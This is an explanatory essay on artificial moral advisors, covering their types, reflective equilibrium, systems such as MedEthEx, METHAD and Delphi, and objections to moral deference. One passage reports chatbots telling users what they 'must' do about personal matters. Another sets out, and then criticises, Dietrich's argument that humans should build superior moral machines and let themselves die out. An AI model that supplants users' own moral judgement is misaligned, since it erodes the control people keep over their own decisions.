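# Types of artificial moral advisors and their relation to human moral judgement

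## What artificial moral advisors are and how they are classified

An artificial moral advisor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that a person can consult about what they ought to do, but that does not act for them. The question may be as small as which eggs to buy or serious enough for a family to argue over for months. When the philosophical literature on these systems took shape in the mid-2010s, nearly all of them existed only as proposals. People now use general-purpose chatbots as moral advisors. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, observes that people often ask chatbots moral questions, mostly without telling anyone, although nobody built the chatbots for that purpose.

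The term "artificial moral advisor" comes from Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They meant software that takes in a user's moral criteria, gathers the relevant facts and works out which option best meets those criteria. Their opening example is a person who cares about the environment and does not know which bin to put an empty cup in so that it reaches a recycling plant. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reserves the term for systems that help people develop morally through Socratic dialogue. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, prefer the term "artificial ethics assistant" and apply it only to systems designed to improve moral thinking, which would exclude ordinary chatbots. A definition by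 use, which counts any AI system that people consult about what they ought to do, fits current practice better.

An invented case helps show how these systems differ. Nadia's father has dementia. Years ago, while he was well, he asked her to promise never to move him to a care home, and she did. Home care is becoming unsafe. Twice this winter he left the gas on, and one night a neighbour found him in the street. Nadia has cut her working hours, her husband sits up every other night, and their daughter is falling behind at school. A nearby care home has a free room. Her father can no longer follow a conversation about the promise well enough to release her from it. Nadia wants to know whether moving him would be wrong.

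### Advisors, moral machines and moral drugs

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines able to make moral decisions themselves. The standard example is a driverless car that must choose whom to put at risk. An artificial moral advisor instead leaves the decision to its user. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, describe Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor as a decision aid without full ethical agency, whose user keeps both the power to decide and the responsibility. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* treats the turn from autonomous agents to advisors as a paradigm shift. But Liu and colleagues point out that a system that recommends moral actions still needs some account of morality to work from, and people do not agree on one.

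Advisors also differ from moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make people behave better. Proposed methods include oxytocin, serotonin and magnetic brain stimulation, which mainly affect people's motives. A drug might make Nadia more patient with her father, but it could not advise her on whether her promise still binds her. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) argue that trusting and cooperating are not good in all circumstances, so a moral person also has to interpret situations, deliberate well and have reasons for acting.

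Giubilini and Savulescu see a further advantage in an advisor being separate from the user's mind. Someone who has taken a drug must judge the change in their dispositions with the mind that the drug has altered, whereas a user can consider advice without accepting it. They admit that this solves only part of the problem, because their advisor runs on the user's own criteria and the user will judge its advice by those same criteria. However, advice affects motives only indirectly, and Lara and Deckers concede that AI would, in the first instance, remedy only the cognitive limits on good conduct. An advisor would therefore help Nadia less if she sees what she should do but cannot bring herself to do it.

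### The steps of moral judgement

The question of how much moral judgement a machine could take over assumes that judgement has parts. Nadia's problem involves at least five. She has to notice what matters, including easily missed things such as what her father was afraid of when he asked for the promise. She has to settle which values apply: keeping her word, his safety, fairness to her husband and daughter. She then has to weigh those values against each other, reach a verdict, meaning an all-things-considered judgement about whether moving him is right, wrong or the best option she has, and act on it. The philosopher Peter Singer's account of moral expertise, which Richter summarises, includes many of the same steps: gather information, assess its relevance, combine it with a basic moral position and eliminate bias. Bias can enter at any of the other steps, so eliminating it is not really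 a separate step.

Giubilini and Savulescu name three weaknesses in how people make and act on moral judgements. People are poor processors of information; fear of an outcome, for example, makes it seem more likely than it is. They are poor judges who fail to apply principles they sincerely hold, as when racist intuitions distort the judgements of committed egalitarians. And they are poor agents who fail to act on sound judgements. O'Neill and colleagues give a similar list but add that a person's core values may themselves be mistaken. Someone could have every fact right and apply their values consistently, yet still give promises too much or too little weight. A system that corrected only their facts and consistency would not correct that error.

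The five steps do not have to come in order. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, recount an experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who had consensual sex once, using contraception. Most respondents condemned it at once and looked for reasons afterwards. Many still condemned it after every reason they offered had failed. Liu and colleagues argue, from other work in moral psychology, that people do not consult a stable set of values but rebuild their values to suit the situation and the available options. The steps are therefore better understood as tasks that someone or something has to do, in any order, to reach a good judgement.

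### Reflective equilibrium

If verdicts can come before reasons, a person needs some way of checking each against the other. Philosophers' best-known method aims at reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together. John Rawls described the method as a "process of mutual adjustment of principles and considered judgments". Nelson Goodman had earlier proposed the same kind of procedure for rules of inference, in which we amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it violates a rule we are unwilling to amend.

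According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method starts with judgements, and an initial question is which ones to include. On a permissive view, any opinion may be included. Suppose Nadia is certain that a daughter should not leave her confused father alone with a gas cooker just to keep her word. She also holds the principle that a promise to a parent binds until the parent releases you from it. These conflict, so she might amend the principle to say that a promise binds unless keeping it would seriously harm the person who received it. She then has to test the new principle on other cases, such as whether it would let her override a promise not to have him resuscitated. If she finds that unacceptable, she has to revise either the principle or the judgement.

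So far this is narrow reflective equilibrium. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as one person's considered judgements plus a set of general principles that systematises them, much as a grammar systematises what a speaker already knows how to say. The principles then extend to cases about which the person had no confident view. Wide reflective equilibrium also includes rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Nadia would have to consider the utilitarian view, on which the wellbeing of everyone in the house counts equally, and perhaps the opposing view that a promise to someone who can no longer release you is more binding than other promises. The method does not assume that anyone ever reaches equilibrium or that there is only one to reach, so two careful daughters could end up with different answers.

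Giubilini and Savulescu hope that an advisor would help users reach both narrow and wide equilibrium, and they think it would do so precisely when its advice seems wrong. For example, a user who asks to be altruistic in the utilitarian way might be advised to give half their income to charity. If that seems wrong, the user decides how to adjust. They might raise their standards to match the advice, settle for giving a third, or conclude that utilitarianism asks too much and look for another theory, which would move them from narrow to wide equilibrium.

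### Lara and Deckers's three types

The most widely used classification is Lara and Deckers's. It begins with "exhaustive enhancement", which leaves moral decisions entirely to the machine. A designer builds in the conception of morality they consider valid, and everyone, including the designer, then follows the machine's decisions. In the direct model, the machine controls behaviour itself, for instance through a brain implant. In the indirect model, a machine or a political system penalises anyone who deviates.

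A brain implant that controlled Nadia's body to move her father would not be an advisor in any useful sense, because she would no longer be the one acting. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) places such implants in the same category as milder systems that only suggest a finished judgement. These milder systems are verdict-giving advisors, which reach a verdict using values the user did not choose. For example, Nadia describes her situation, and the system answers that she should move her father.

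In "auxiliary enhancement", the user supplies the criteria, the machine uses them to process information and give advice, and the user considers the advice before deciding. Lara and Deckers cite two designs. In the first, which they attribute to Savulescu and Maslen, the user picks values from a broad list and ranks them. In the second, by Giubilini and Savulescu, the user may instead choose a ready-made version of the advisor, such as one programmed by Catholic experts, within basic moral limits that apply to everybody. Both are principle-applying advisors, which work out what the user's values imply for a case. If Nadia ranks safety above promise-keeping, the system will probably recommend the care home, but it may recommend more help at home if she reverses the ranking.

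Lara and Deckers's own proposal, the Socratic assistant, is a questioning advisor that starts with no list of values. Nadia gives the first answer, and the system examines it by asking whether she has evidence that the home would be safer, what she and her father meant by "care home" when she made the promise, and whether she would accept the same argument from her brother. It could also warn her that she is too short of sleep to decide well tonight. Nadia makes the final decision, and the system could then help her work out how to carry it out.

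The table shows how the steps divide between Nadia and the system in a typical version of each type.

| Step | Verdict-giving advisor | Principle-applying advisor | Questioning advisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing what matters | System | System, guided by Nadia's criteria | Nadia, with the system pointing out gaps |
| Settling which values apply | Designer | Nadia, usually in advance | Nadia, under questioning |
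| Weighing them | System | System, using the ranking Nadia gave it | Nadia, with the system testing her consistency |
| Reaching a verdict | System | System proposes, Nadia accepts or rejects | Nadia |
| Acting | Nadia | Nadia | Nadia, with practical advice if she wants it |

On Lara and Deckers' own account, there are two types, exhaustive and auxiliary, and the Socratic assistant is one kind of auxiliary enhancement. They contrast their proposal with "other auxiliary approaches", and they want its programming to keep it an auxiliary aid and prevent it from becoming exhaustive. Their readers, including Liu and colleagues and Giubilini and colleagues, often treat exhaustive, auxiliary and Socratic as three separate types.

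Other authors place artificial moral advisors on a spectrum. For Volkman and Gabriels, proposals range from those that supplement human judgement to those that supplant it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, also put exhaustive and auxiliary systems on one spectrum, but they then divide advisors into authority machines, which give advice for the user to take at face value, and inspiration machines, which give the user something to think with. This division changes where the principle-applying advisor belongs. Lara and Deckers group it with the Socratic assistant because the user takes part, while Landes and colleagues group it with the verdict-giving systems because the user still receives an answer. They disagree in substance about whether it has more in common with an oracle or a good questioner, though the vocabulary tends to hide this.

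### Whose values go in, and what comes back

The disagreement is easier to handle if we separate whose values a system works from (its input) from whether it gives the user a command, a recommendation or a question (its output). "Exhaustive" suggests a system that works from the designer's values and gives commands, "auxiliary" one that works from the user's values and gives recommendations, and "Socratic" one that has no preset values and asks questions. These pairings are common, but other combinations are possible.

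*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) proposes a system that has no obvious place in Lara and Deckers's scheme. The system works from abstract values, such as loyalty and fairness, that "the relevant moral authorities" have set in advance for the population it serves, rather than from principles supplied by the user. It resembles exhaustive enhancement in this respect, but its purpose is to give users all the moral considerations they need to make an informed decision of their own. Nadia, for example, would learn what loyalty and fairness might each mean in her situation before making her decision.

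There are more options for the input values than "the designer's" and "the user's". A user who picks the Catholic version of Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor has chosen the source of the values without choosing each value. Giubilini and colleagues go further and propose a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text, the basis of today's chatbots) that would infer a person's values from their writing, social media activity and past decisions. They argue that values shift with experience and that people cannot always identify their own by introspection. If Nadia has put her father first for ten years while describing herself as someone who puts her children first, such a system might detect the discrepancy. It is less clear in what sense the inferred values would be hers than when she ranks a list herself.

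Classifying advisors by their output can also go wrong, because the grammar of a sentence does not settle its function. Landes and colleagues give the example of a machine that asks whether you are sure you want the steak and not the vegan pizza, a question that can easily convey a verdict. An assertion, meanwhile, can serve as something to argue with if the user takes it that way. The function of an output therefore depends partly on the user's stance, which a designer can encourage but not guarantee.

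### Other ways of dividing the field

The earliest of these proposals already mixed the types. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) imagined an AI that would monitor, prompt and advise. They distinguished a strong moral AI, which Lara and Deckers equate with exhaustive enhancement, from a weaker one whose settings match its user's moral commitments. The weaker one is usually classified as a principle-applying advisor, but much of what it does is not applying principles. As O'Neill and colleagues describe it, one component monitors conditions that impair judgement, such as stress and lack of sleep, and another tracks the user's moral goals. A "moral reasoning prompter" leads the user through questions, including whether the act would cross a line they had promised not to cross and whether they expect to feel shame or remorse. For Nadia, this would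 be close to a Socratic conversation.

O'Neill and colleagues classify the help by when it arrives. Preparatory help, which can be advice or training, comes before a person faces the case. On-the-spot help comes during deliberation, either as advice or as "facilitation", meaning support for part of the user's own thinking, such as spotting a relevant feature of the situation. Timing, which the input and output questions don't cover, can affect how useful the help is. For example, a system that had asked Nadia years ago what she would do if keeping the promise became dangerous might have helped her more than any system she can consult now.

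Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, divide an advisor's work by what a person facing a dilemma needs: identifying the dilemma, presenting it and settling it. They add a fourth ability, helping users reflect on their preferences before and after the choice. In their example of identification, an advisor warns someone about to start a washing machine that the power grid is under strain and that extra demand may bring coal plants into use. Without the warning, the person would not have known that comfort and ecology were in conflict.

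They also give identification a mathematical form. For each action *a* and each moral value *m*, the system estimates a score Q(*a*, *m*) for how well the action serves the value. It divides this by Qth(*a*, *m*), the score the action would have had if it had always served that value perfectly. The user sets a threshold ζ for each value, between 0 and 100%. An action is acceptable if, for every value,

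Q(*a*, *m*) / Qth(*a*, *m*) ≥ ζ(*m*),

and the user faces a dilemma if no available action is acceptable. Suppose that keeping Nadia's father at home scores 95% on promise-keeping and 40% on safety, while the care home scores 10% and 90%. If she demands at least 60% on both, neither option passes and she has a dilemma. If she lowers her threshold for promise-keeping to 5%, the care home passes and the dilemma is gone, though nothing about her father has changed. Tassella and colleagues regard this dependence on the user as a merit, since it keeps a human being in the loop. It also means that even the modest job of saying "this is a dilemma" rests on numbers that somebody had to choose.

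These schemes classify designs, but a single chatbot can act as more than one type of advisor. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes conversations of roughly ten to more than two hundred exchanges in which the chatbot told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, careers and other personal matters. It did not direct them back to their own values, and users asked it whether what they were doing was okay. For those users, the chatbot was a verdict-giving advisor, whatever its makers intended. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026), which compares several personas for moral assistance, recommends deliberately switching between them. The system would take on a Socratic persona when a user asks to explore their values, then return to a default persona, the "Virtue Exemplar". It would stop the questioning immediately if there were signs of suicide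 risk. With systems like these, the three types describe individual exchanges better than they describe products. In one evening, the same chatbot could ask Nadia a searching question about her promise, then list considerations under headings she had chosen, and then, if she asked, give her an answer.

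## Advisors that supply the verdict

The argument for letting a machine supply the verdict has three premises. First, people judge moral matters badly, because they are biased, get tired and favour themselves and those close to them. Second, a machine could lack these faults. Third, anyone who wants to do right should follow the better judge when one is available. If all three hold, Nadia, who has not slept properly for weeks and can hardly be impartial between her father and her daughter, should describe her situation to the machine and do what it recommends.

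The second premise, that a machine without human faults is the better judge, holds only if the machine has no worse faults of its own. Some of the supposed human faults may also be useful. Volkman and Gabriels doubt that consistency is always a virtue, since killing in self-defence and killing for gain both break the rule against killing but call for different judgements. Partiality is also hard to dismiss as a fault, because Nadia's promise matters partly because the man with dementia is her own father. Fatigue is more clearly a fault, since lack of sleep doesn't improve anyone's judgement.

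### Dietrich's extreme version

The philosopher Eric Dietrich takes this argument to its extreme in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, a 2011 chapter. He argues that people become more moral through what he calls the Copernican turn. A child learns that other people have fears, hopes and pains like the child's own, and then reasons that since I matter and others are like me, others matter too. This step takes sympathy as well as reasoning. Human beings are unlikely ever to complete it, he argues, because evolution gave them strong preferences for their kin, for their group and for mating, and he traces child abuse, racism and rape to these preferences. Machines would not have this evolutionary past, so if they had sympathy, they would complete the turn at once and recognise slavery as wrong as soon as they considered it. He concludes that because morality requires us to become more moral, we have a duty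 to build such machines and then let ourselves die out.

The weakest part of Dietrich's argument is his claim that machines would have sympathy. He reasons that humans are conscious machines with human-level intelligence, so an equally intelligent machine would almost certainly be conscious too, and making the Copernican turn would then give it sympathy. But the conscious beings he reasons from all evolved, and his case for machines depends on their not having evolved. He therefore cannot safely assume that they would share our consciousness and lack our vices.

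Even if machines judged better than we do, that would not justify human extinction, because we could ask them for advice. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* also argues for engineering human extinction, but on the grounds that artificial creatures could have better lives, which is a separate question from how well they would judge. Even a completed Copernican turn would settle little for Nadia. She already knows that her father, her husband and her daughter all matter, but not whether her promise outweighs what keeping it does to them.

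Exhaustive enhancement would keep human beings alive but take the decision away from them. Lara and Deckers think that the direct model, in which the machine controls behaviour, would mean the death of morality, because people would carry out decisions they had no part in making. They see a similar problem in the indirect model, which relies on penalties. If the system classes every deviation as immoral, people have a strong incentive to comply, and those in charge might tolerate very little deviation. The systems that researchers built fit neither model, because each returned a verdict that the user was free to ignore.

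### MedEthEx

In the mid-2000s two computer scientists, Michael Anderson and Chris Armen, and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson set out to make ethics computable. Their first program, JEREMY, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. According to *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), the user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure an action would give each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that is. The program converts the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products.

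Suppose Nadia rates the move to the care home as very unpleasant for her father (−2) with medium likelihood (0.5), and as somewhat pleasant (1) and very likely (0.8) for herself, her husband and her daughter. The total is −1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.4. She rates staying at home as somewhat pleasant for her father with medium likelihood, and as somewhat unpleasant and very likely for the other three. That total is 0.5 − 2.4 = −1.9, so JEREMY would recommend the move. The promise affects the totals only to the extent that breaking it makes somebody unhappy.

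Anderson and colleagues gave up this theory because it can permit violating one person's rights for the sake of a greater total good. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm, and that each binds us unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross offered no procedure beyond intuition for telling which duty is stronger, and they feared that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. With MedEthEx, they tried to learn the missing procedure from ethicists' answers.

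MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Someone scores each action on three duties, which are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores run from −2 (seriously violated) to +2 (satisfied as far as possible). The dilemma allows 18 combinations of scores, and the program learned from four of them. In the table, each number is the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, so positive numbers favour trying again.

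| What the patient refuses, and why | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Ethicists' answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
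| Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, because of resignation that the doctor puts down to depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

A technique called inductive logic programming then searched for conditions that fit all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The conditions it found for trying again come down to this:

autonomy ≥ −2, and either avoiding harm ≥ 1 or doing good ≥ 3.

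A fully autonomous refusal always puts the autonomy figure at −3, so the rule accepts it even if the patient will die. When the refusal is less than fully autonomous, the rule favours trying again if this could prevent any harm or the loss of a large benefit. Of the 18 cases, it favours accepting the refusal in 11 and trying again in seven. The researchers did not write this rule themselves, and they were pleased to find that it gave harm more weight than benefit, as Ross had.

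The program took over only part of the judging. Someone still had to work out whether a patient's refusal came from religious conviction or from depression, and put a number on it. The interface's questions helped, but the health worker still had to notice most of the relevant details. Anderson and colleagues started with an advisor for practical reasons: people could supply the facts, the public would accept advice more easily than autonomous moral machines, and the program could hand a decision back where experts disagreed. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* describes a later system that can justify a choice by tracing it to the cases behind the relevant part of its rule.

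### A clinical algorithm for many kinds of case

MedEthEx did not get beyond an early prototype, and hospitals face many other dilemmas. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, tried to cover more of them with a system called METHAD. The user answers up to twenty questions on matters such as the patient's capacity to decide, how well any written instructions fit the situation, and how the treatment would probably affect the length and quality of the patient's life. The answers go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for a named concept, such as autonomy, and each connection has a positive or negative weight. Each node adds up its weighted inputs, maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 and passes it on. After several rounds the values settle, and the final node gives a number between 0 (strongly against the treatment)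 and 1 (strongly in favour).

A genetic algorithm set the strengths of METHAD's connections. It starts with random guesses, keeps those whose outputs come closest to known answers, and combines and mutates them over many generations. The known answers came from 69 cases in medical ethics casebooks. Where a book gave no answer, the team's ethicists supplied the one a clinical ethics committee would most likely give. The team trained the system on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits. If any output of 0.5 or more counts as approval, METHAD agreed with the human answer in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases.

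Random guessing would get 50% on yes-or-no questions, so 75% is a respectable start for a small pilot but far too low for use in a hospital. That 75% is an average, and agreement varied widely by type of case. On unseen cases, it was 92% for patients' refusals of treatment, 60% for requests for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, though the mental health figure means little because it comes from only three cases.

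METHAD performed poorly on cases in which competent patients refuse a highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. Its outputs leaned towards treating them against their will, by 0.3 to 0.6 more than the ethicists' answers. Many of the training cases paired a large benefit and little risk with a recommendation to treat, so the network had too few examples of a patient's wishes overriding those factors. The error shrank when Meier and colleagues added variants in which autonomy was decisive. They left out justice, the fourth principle in the standard list for medical ethics, because there is no consensus on how to distribute care fairly.

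Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, think that a system trained on committees' verdicts can at best match the committees. Software for detecting lung cancer can outperform radiologists because later tests show who had cancer, including patients whose early scans the radiologists misread. Ethics has no such later test. The three authors concede that pooling many committees' verdicts might cancel out some individual mistakes, but METHAD's training cases were rather obvious. It is unclear that the same trade-offs hold in a hard case, such as whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life.

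Demaree-Cotton and colleagues see more promise in letting anyone inspect the weights. Suppose a committee rejects a recommendation because it gives the patient's welfare too little weight. The committee then has to explain why welfare should count for more, a reason it might otherwise have left unstated. This benefit comes from arguing with the verdict, so a committee that simply adopted the verdict would miss it.

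### Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put Delphi online in October 2021. Anyone could type in an act in ordinary words and get a short verdict, without filling in a questionnaire. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi was a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Changing a few words could change the verdict. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

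Delphi agreed with the crowd on 92.8% of the judgements kept out of its training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then one of the best language models. The test items came from the same collection as Delphi's training items, and GPT-3 had not had that training. The result shows that a model can learn to predict this kind of judgement very well, but not that the crowd was right.

Delphi fared worse with the public than it had in testing. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi found it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but not $15 billion. Visitors easily got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Jiang and colleagues themselves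 reported biases and inconsistencies, and Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes them as saying that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as descriptive, meaning that it predicted people's ethical judgements. They linked this to an early proposal by Rawls to build ethics up from the moral opinions of many people. But Rawls later added that we must sometimes reject widely held beliefs that conflict with justice, and Delphi had no mechanism for doing so. Someone who types in a question and reads "It's wrong" will also probably take it as a verdict rather than a prediction of what people would think.

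All three systems are no longer current. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the Delphi study, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) noted that millions of people were already relying on AI systems such as chatbots to help them make decisions.

### Four objections to obeying the machine

Lara and Deckers object to exhaustive enhancement, and the lack of an agreed moral theory is an obvious obstacle to it. They argue that offering both a utilitarian machine and a Kantian one would make things worse, because people who had surrendered their judgement to different machines could never come to agree. One possible solution is to generalise from what people actually think, but when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked more than two million people how driverless cars should behave in moral dilemmas, the answers varied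 significantly between cultures.

A better reply is that people can agree about cases while disagreeing about theory. Anderson and colleagues chose medical ethics partly because its experts agree more than those in other fields, and MedEthEx needed them to agree only about particular patients. The reply works only as far as experts do agree. Meier and colleagues avoided the dispute between the grand theories by using mid-level principles, but they met a similar dispute when they came to the principle of justice. An advisor that is dependable only where experts already agree could still help a junior doctor on a night shift, but it would be much less useful to a family that has been arguing for months.

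Machines can also go wrong through programming errors or a short circuit that alters a component. Defenders may answer that a machine with superior moral capacities would correct such faults itself, but this assumes that it has those capacities. A simpler defence is that people err too, so occasional faults do not make the machine the worse judge. This is fair as a comparison of averages, but people make different errors and catch each other's, whereas a fault in a machine that everybody obeys misleads everybody in the same way. Volkman and Gabriels argue that there is no standard for checking the machine unless people keep judging for themselves. Meier and colleagues could spot METHAD's error about refusals only because they already knew what the answer should be.

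Volkman and Gabriels also recall the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought one of its moves was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. A machine might likewise be right about morality when it seems wrong to us. But moral disputes have no final result that settles who was right, the way the outcome of a Go game settles whether a strategy worked.

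Lara and Deckers object that machines cannot make genuine moral judgements. They give the example of Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and sees nothing wrong with it. On an island he finds animals that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species. A computer could reason from the principle that people may eat mussels, plus some measure of similarity, to the conclusion that Geoff may cook these too. But if the animals spoke to him just as he was about to put them into boiling water, Geoff might be so touched that he changed his mind. Lara and Deckers think a computer could not respond in this way, because it relies on parameters that someone specified in advance, and because moral judgement takes emotional sensitivity, which no computer they know of has.

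The point about parameters applies well to MedEthEx, whose three duties could not accommodate a wholly new feature of a case. It applies less well to Delphi, and it fails for today's language models. If Geoff told a chatbot that his shellfish had started talking, the answer would very probably change, although nobody had written a rule for it. The point about emotion may still be right, but perhaps an advisor doesn't need emotion. A person who felt nothing for the animals could still tell Geoff, correctly, not to boil creatures that talk to him. Advice needs to respond to the relevant facts, and researchers can test whether it does. Part of the objection still holds, because Geoff may notice something on the beach that he would never have thought to type.

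One worry is that these advisors would hold back moral progress. In the 19th century many people held views about slavery and the role of women that few would defend now, and a machine with the values of that time would have helped preserve those views. Lara and Deckers follow John Stuart Mill in holding that nobody can challenge an established morality without rival views. Volkman and Gabriels give the example of Rosa Parks, who broke the law in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Anger at injustice drove the movement that followed, but a machine that complied with existing norms and laws would have advised her to give up the seat.

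Retraining the machine as opinion changed would help little if people took their opinions from the machine, because the new training data would mostly repeat the old. Dietrich would expect a morally superior machine to lead moral progress rather than fall behind it. This is the best reply available, but it requires a machine that can avoid repeating the moral errors in its training and people who can tell when it has done so.

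### When the user may refuse

Letting people decline a recommendation weakens some of these objections much more than others. The worry about progress becomes much weaker, because people can continue to disagree and engineers can use their judgements to correct the system. That worry returns if people rarely refuse the advice, which could happen even without penalties if a few advisors served most of the world and people usually followed them. Disagreement about theory also becomes less serious if users know which theory the machine follows. A Kantian can discount a utilitarian machine's advice only if she knows the machine is utilitarian. A machine's lack of feeling matters less when Geoff can look at the animals himself before he decides.

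Freedom to refuse hardly changes the problem of error, because it protects Nadia from a bad verdict only if she can tell that it is bad, and she consulted the machine because she could not tell what was right. If she rejects every verdict that seems wrong to her, the advisor cannot correct her mistakes, but if she accepts such verdicts, she has no defence against the advisor's mistakes and is open to the charge of blind faith. People face the same difficulty with human advisors, though they can usually learn more about a human advisor's record and motives. Knowing when to refuse is also a skill, which constant reliance on advice might weaken.

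### What language models change

Much of this debate assumed a machine that follows rules somebody had chosen. Richter observes that the designer of such a system has to decide in advance which principle takes priority, and that there can be no discussion of the reasons. A language model has no complete list of such priorities. Developers steer its behaviour, sometimes with written principles, but its training text also shapes its moral outputs, so these may match neither the developer's theory nor the user's.

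Using a language model makes the advisor more flexible, but it weakens one of the main reasons for handing over the verdict, which was consistency. MedEthEx always produced the same verdict from the same scores, whereas Richter warns that language models may struggle to stay coherent from one case to the next. Language models are also harder to inspect. Anyone can read MedEthEx's rule or look up METHAD's weights. A chatbot gives its reasons in words, but *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) points out that these may not be the reasons why it produced the answer.

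Meier discusses an early test in which researchers asked ChatGPT about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section despite a risk to her and the baby. ChatGPT went through the four principles of medical ethics but made no recommendation. Its answer also implied that overriding a refusal that endangers only the patient is ethically equivalent to overriding one that also endangers her baby. METHAD, which works quite differently, had also got this kind of refusal wrong. Meier attributes the missing recommendation to developers' restrictions on ethical advice, but these do not always hold, since some chatbots tell users what they "must" do. His ideal clinical tool would give a definite numerical verdict and justify it in words, but for now he would leave real decisions to people.

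### What Nadia would hear

MedEthEx could not have helped Nadia, because its rule covers only competent adults who refuse treatment. METHAD also fits her case badly, since moving to a care home is not a medical treatment. If she entered it as one, she would have to answer questions about her father's capacity to decide, any written instructions, how well she knows his wishes, and the effects on the length and quality of his life. Her promise would count only as evidence of what he wants, not as a commitment she made. Her husband's broken nights and her daughter's schoolwork would not count, because METHAD considers only the individual patient. Delphi's verdict would probably have depended on whether she typed "breaking a promise to my father" or "moving my father somewhere safe".

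A current language model could take in the whole story and might answer that Nadia should move him. He asked for the promise before anyone could foresee the gas and the night in the street, keeping it now endangers him and is exhausting the people who look after him, and she can honour what he cared about by visiting often. A sensible friend might give the same advice. But the answer gives her promise less weight than his safety and her family's exhaustion, and Nadia had no part in deciding how much less. She can ask why, and the explanation may convince her. If it does not, she will have to decide whether the machine's verdict is, by itself, any reason to act.

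## Accepting a moral verdict on trust

Suppose Nadia knows that the machine's verdicts on family dilemmas are right nineteen times out of twenty. Its verdict is that she should move her father. She reads its explanation, finds it unconvincing, and moves him anyway because the machine is usually right. This is moral deference, which means accepting a moral verdict because of who or what gave it, without seeing for oneself why it is right. Nobody would object if she relied on a machine in the same way for the dose of her father's tablets. But deferring on a moral question seems different to many philosophers, and *A plea for moral deference* collects some of their words for it, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". Whether that reaction is justified depends on what Nadia still lacks when the verdict is right.

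### The argument from moral understanding

The best-known answer comes from the philosopher Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She separates knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. As *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarises her account, someone with moral understanding can explain why an act is right or wrong, follow someone else's explanation, and reach moral conclusions for herself. Landes and colleagues illustrate the difference with the fall of Constantinople. A student can memorise any number of facts from a historian about the decline of the Byzantine Empire without seeing how they led to the city's fall, because she has to make that connection herself.

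Understanding also carries over to new cases. Knowing only that she should move her father does not help Nadia decide what to do when he begs to come home for Christmas, or when the staff suggest sedating him at night. But if she understands that he asked for the promise because he was afraid of being abandoned, she can work out what the promise still requires of her.

The argument against deference runs as follows:

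1. Acting well takes more than doing the right thing. A person must also do it for the reasons that make it right.
2. Deference passes on the verdict but not a grasp of those reasons.
3. A person who acts on deference therefore falls short of acting well, even when she does the right thing.

Hills goes further and holds that adults have strong reasons not to defer on moral matters at all, even to experts.

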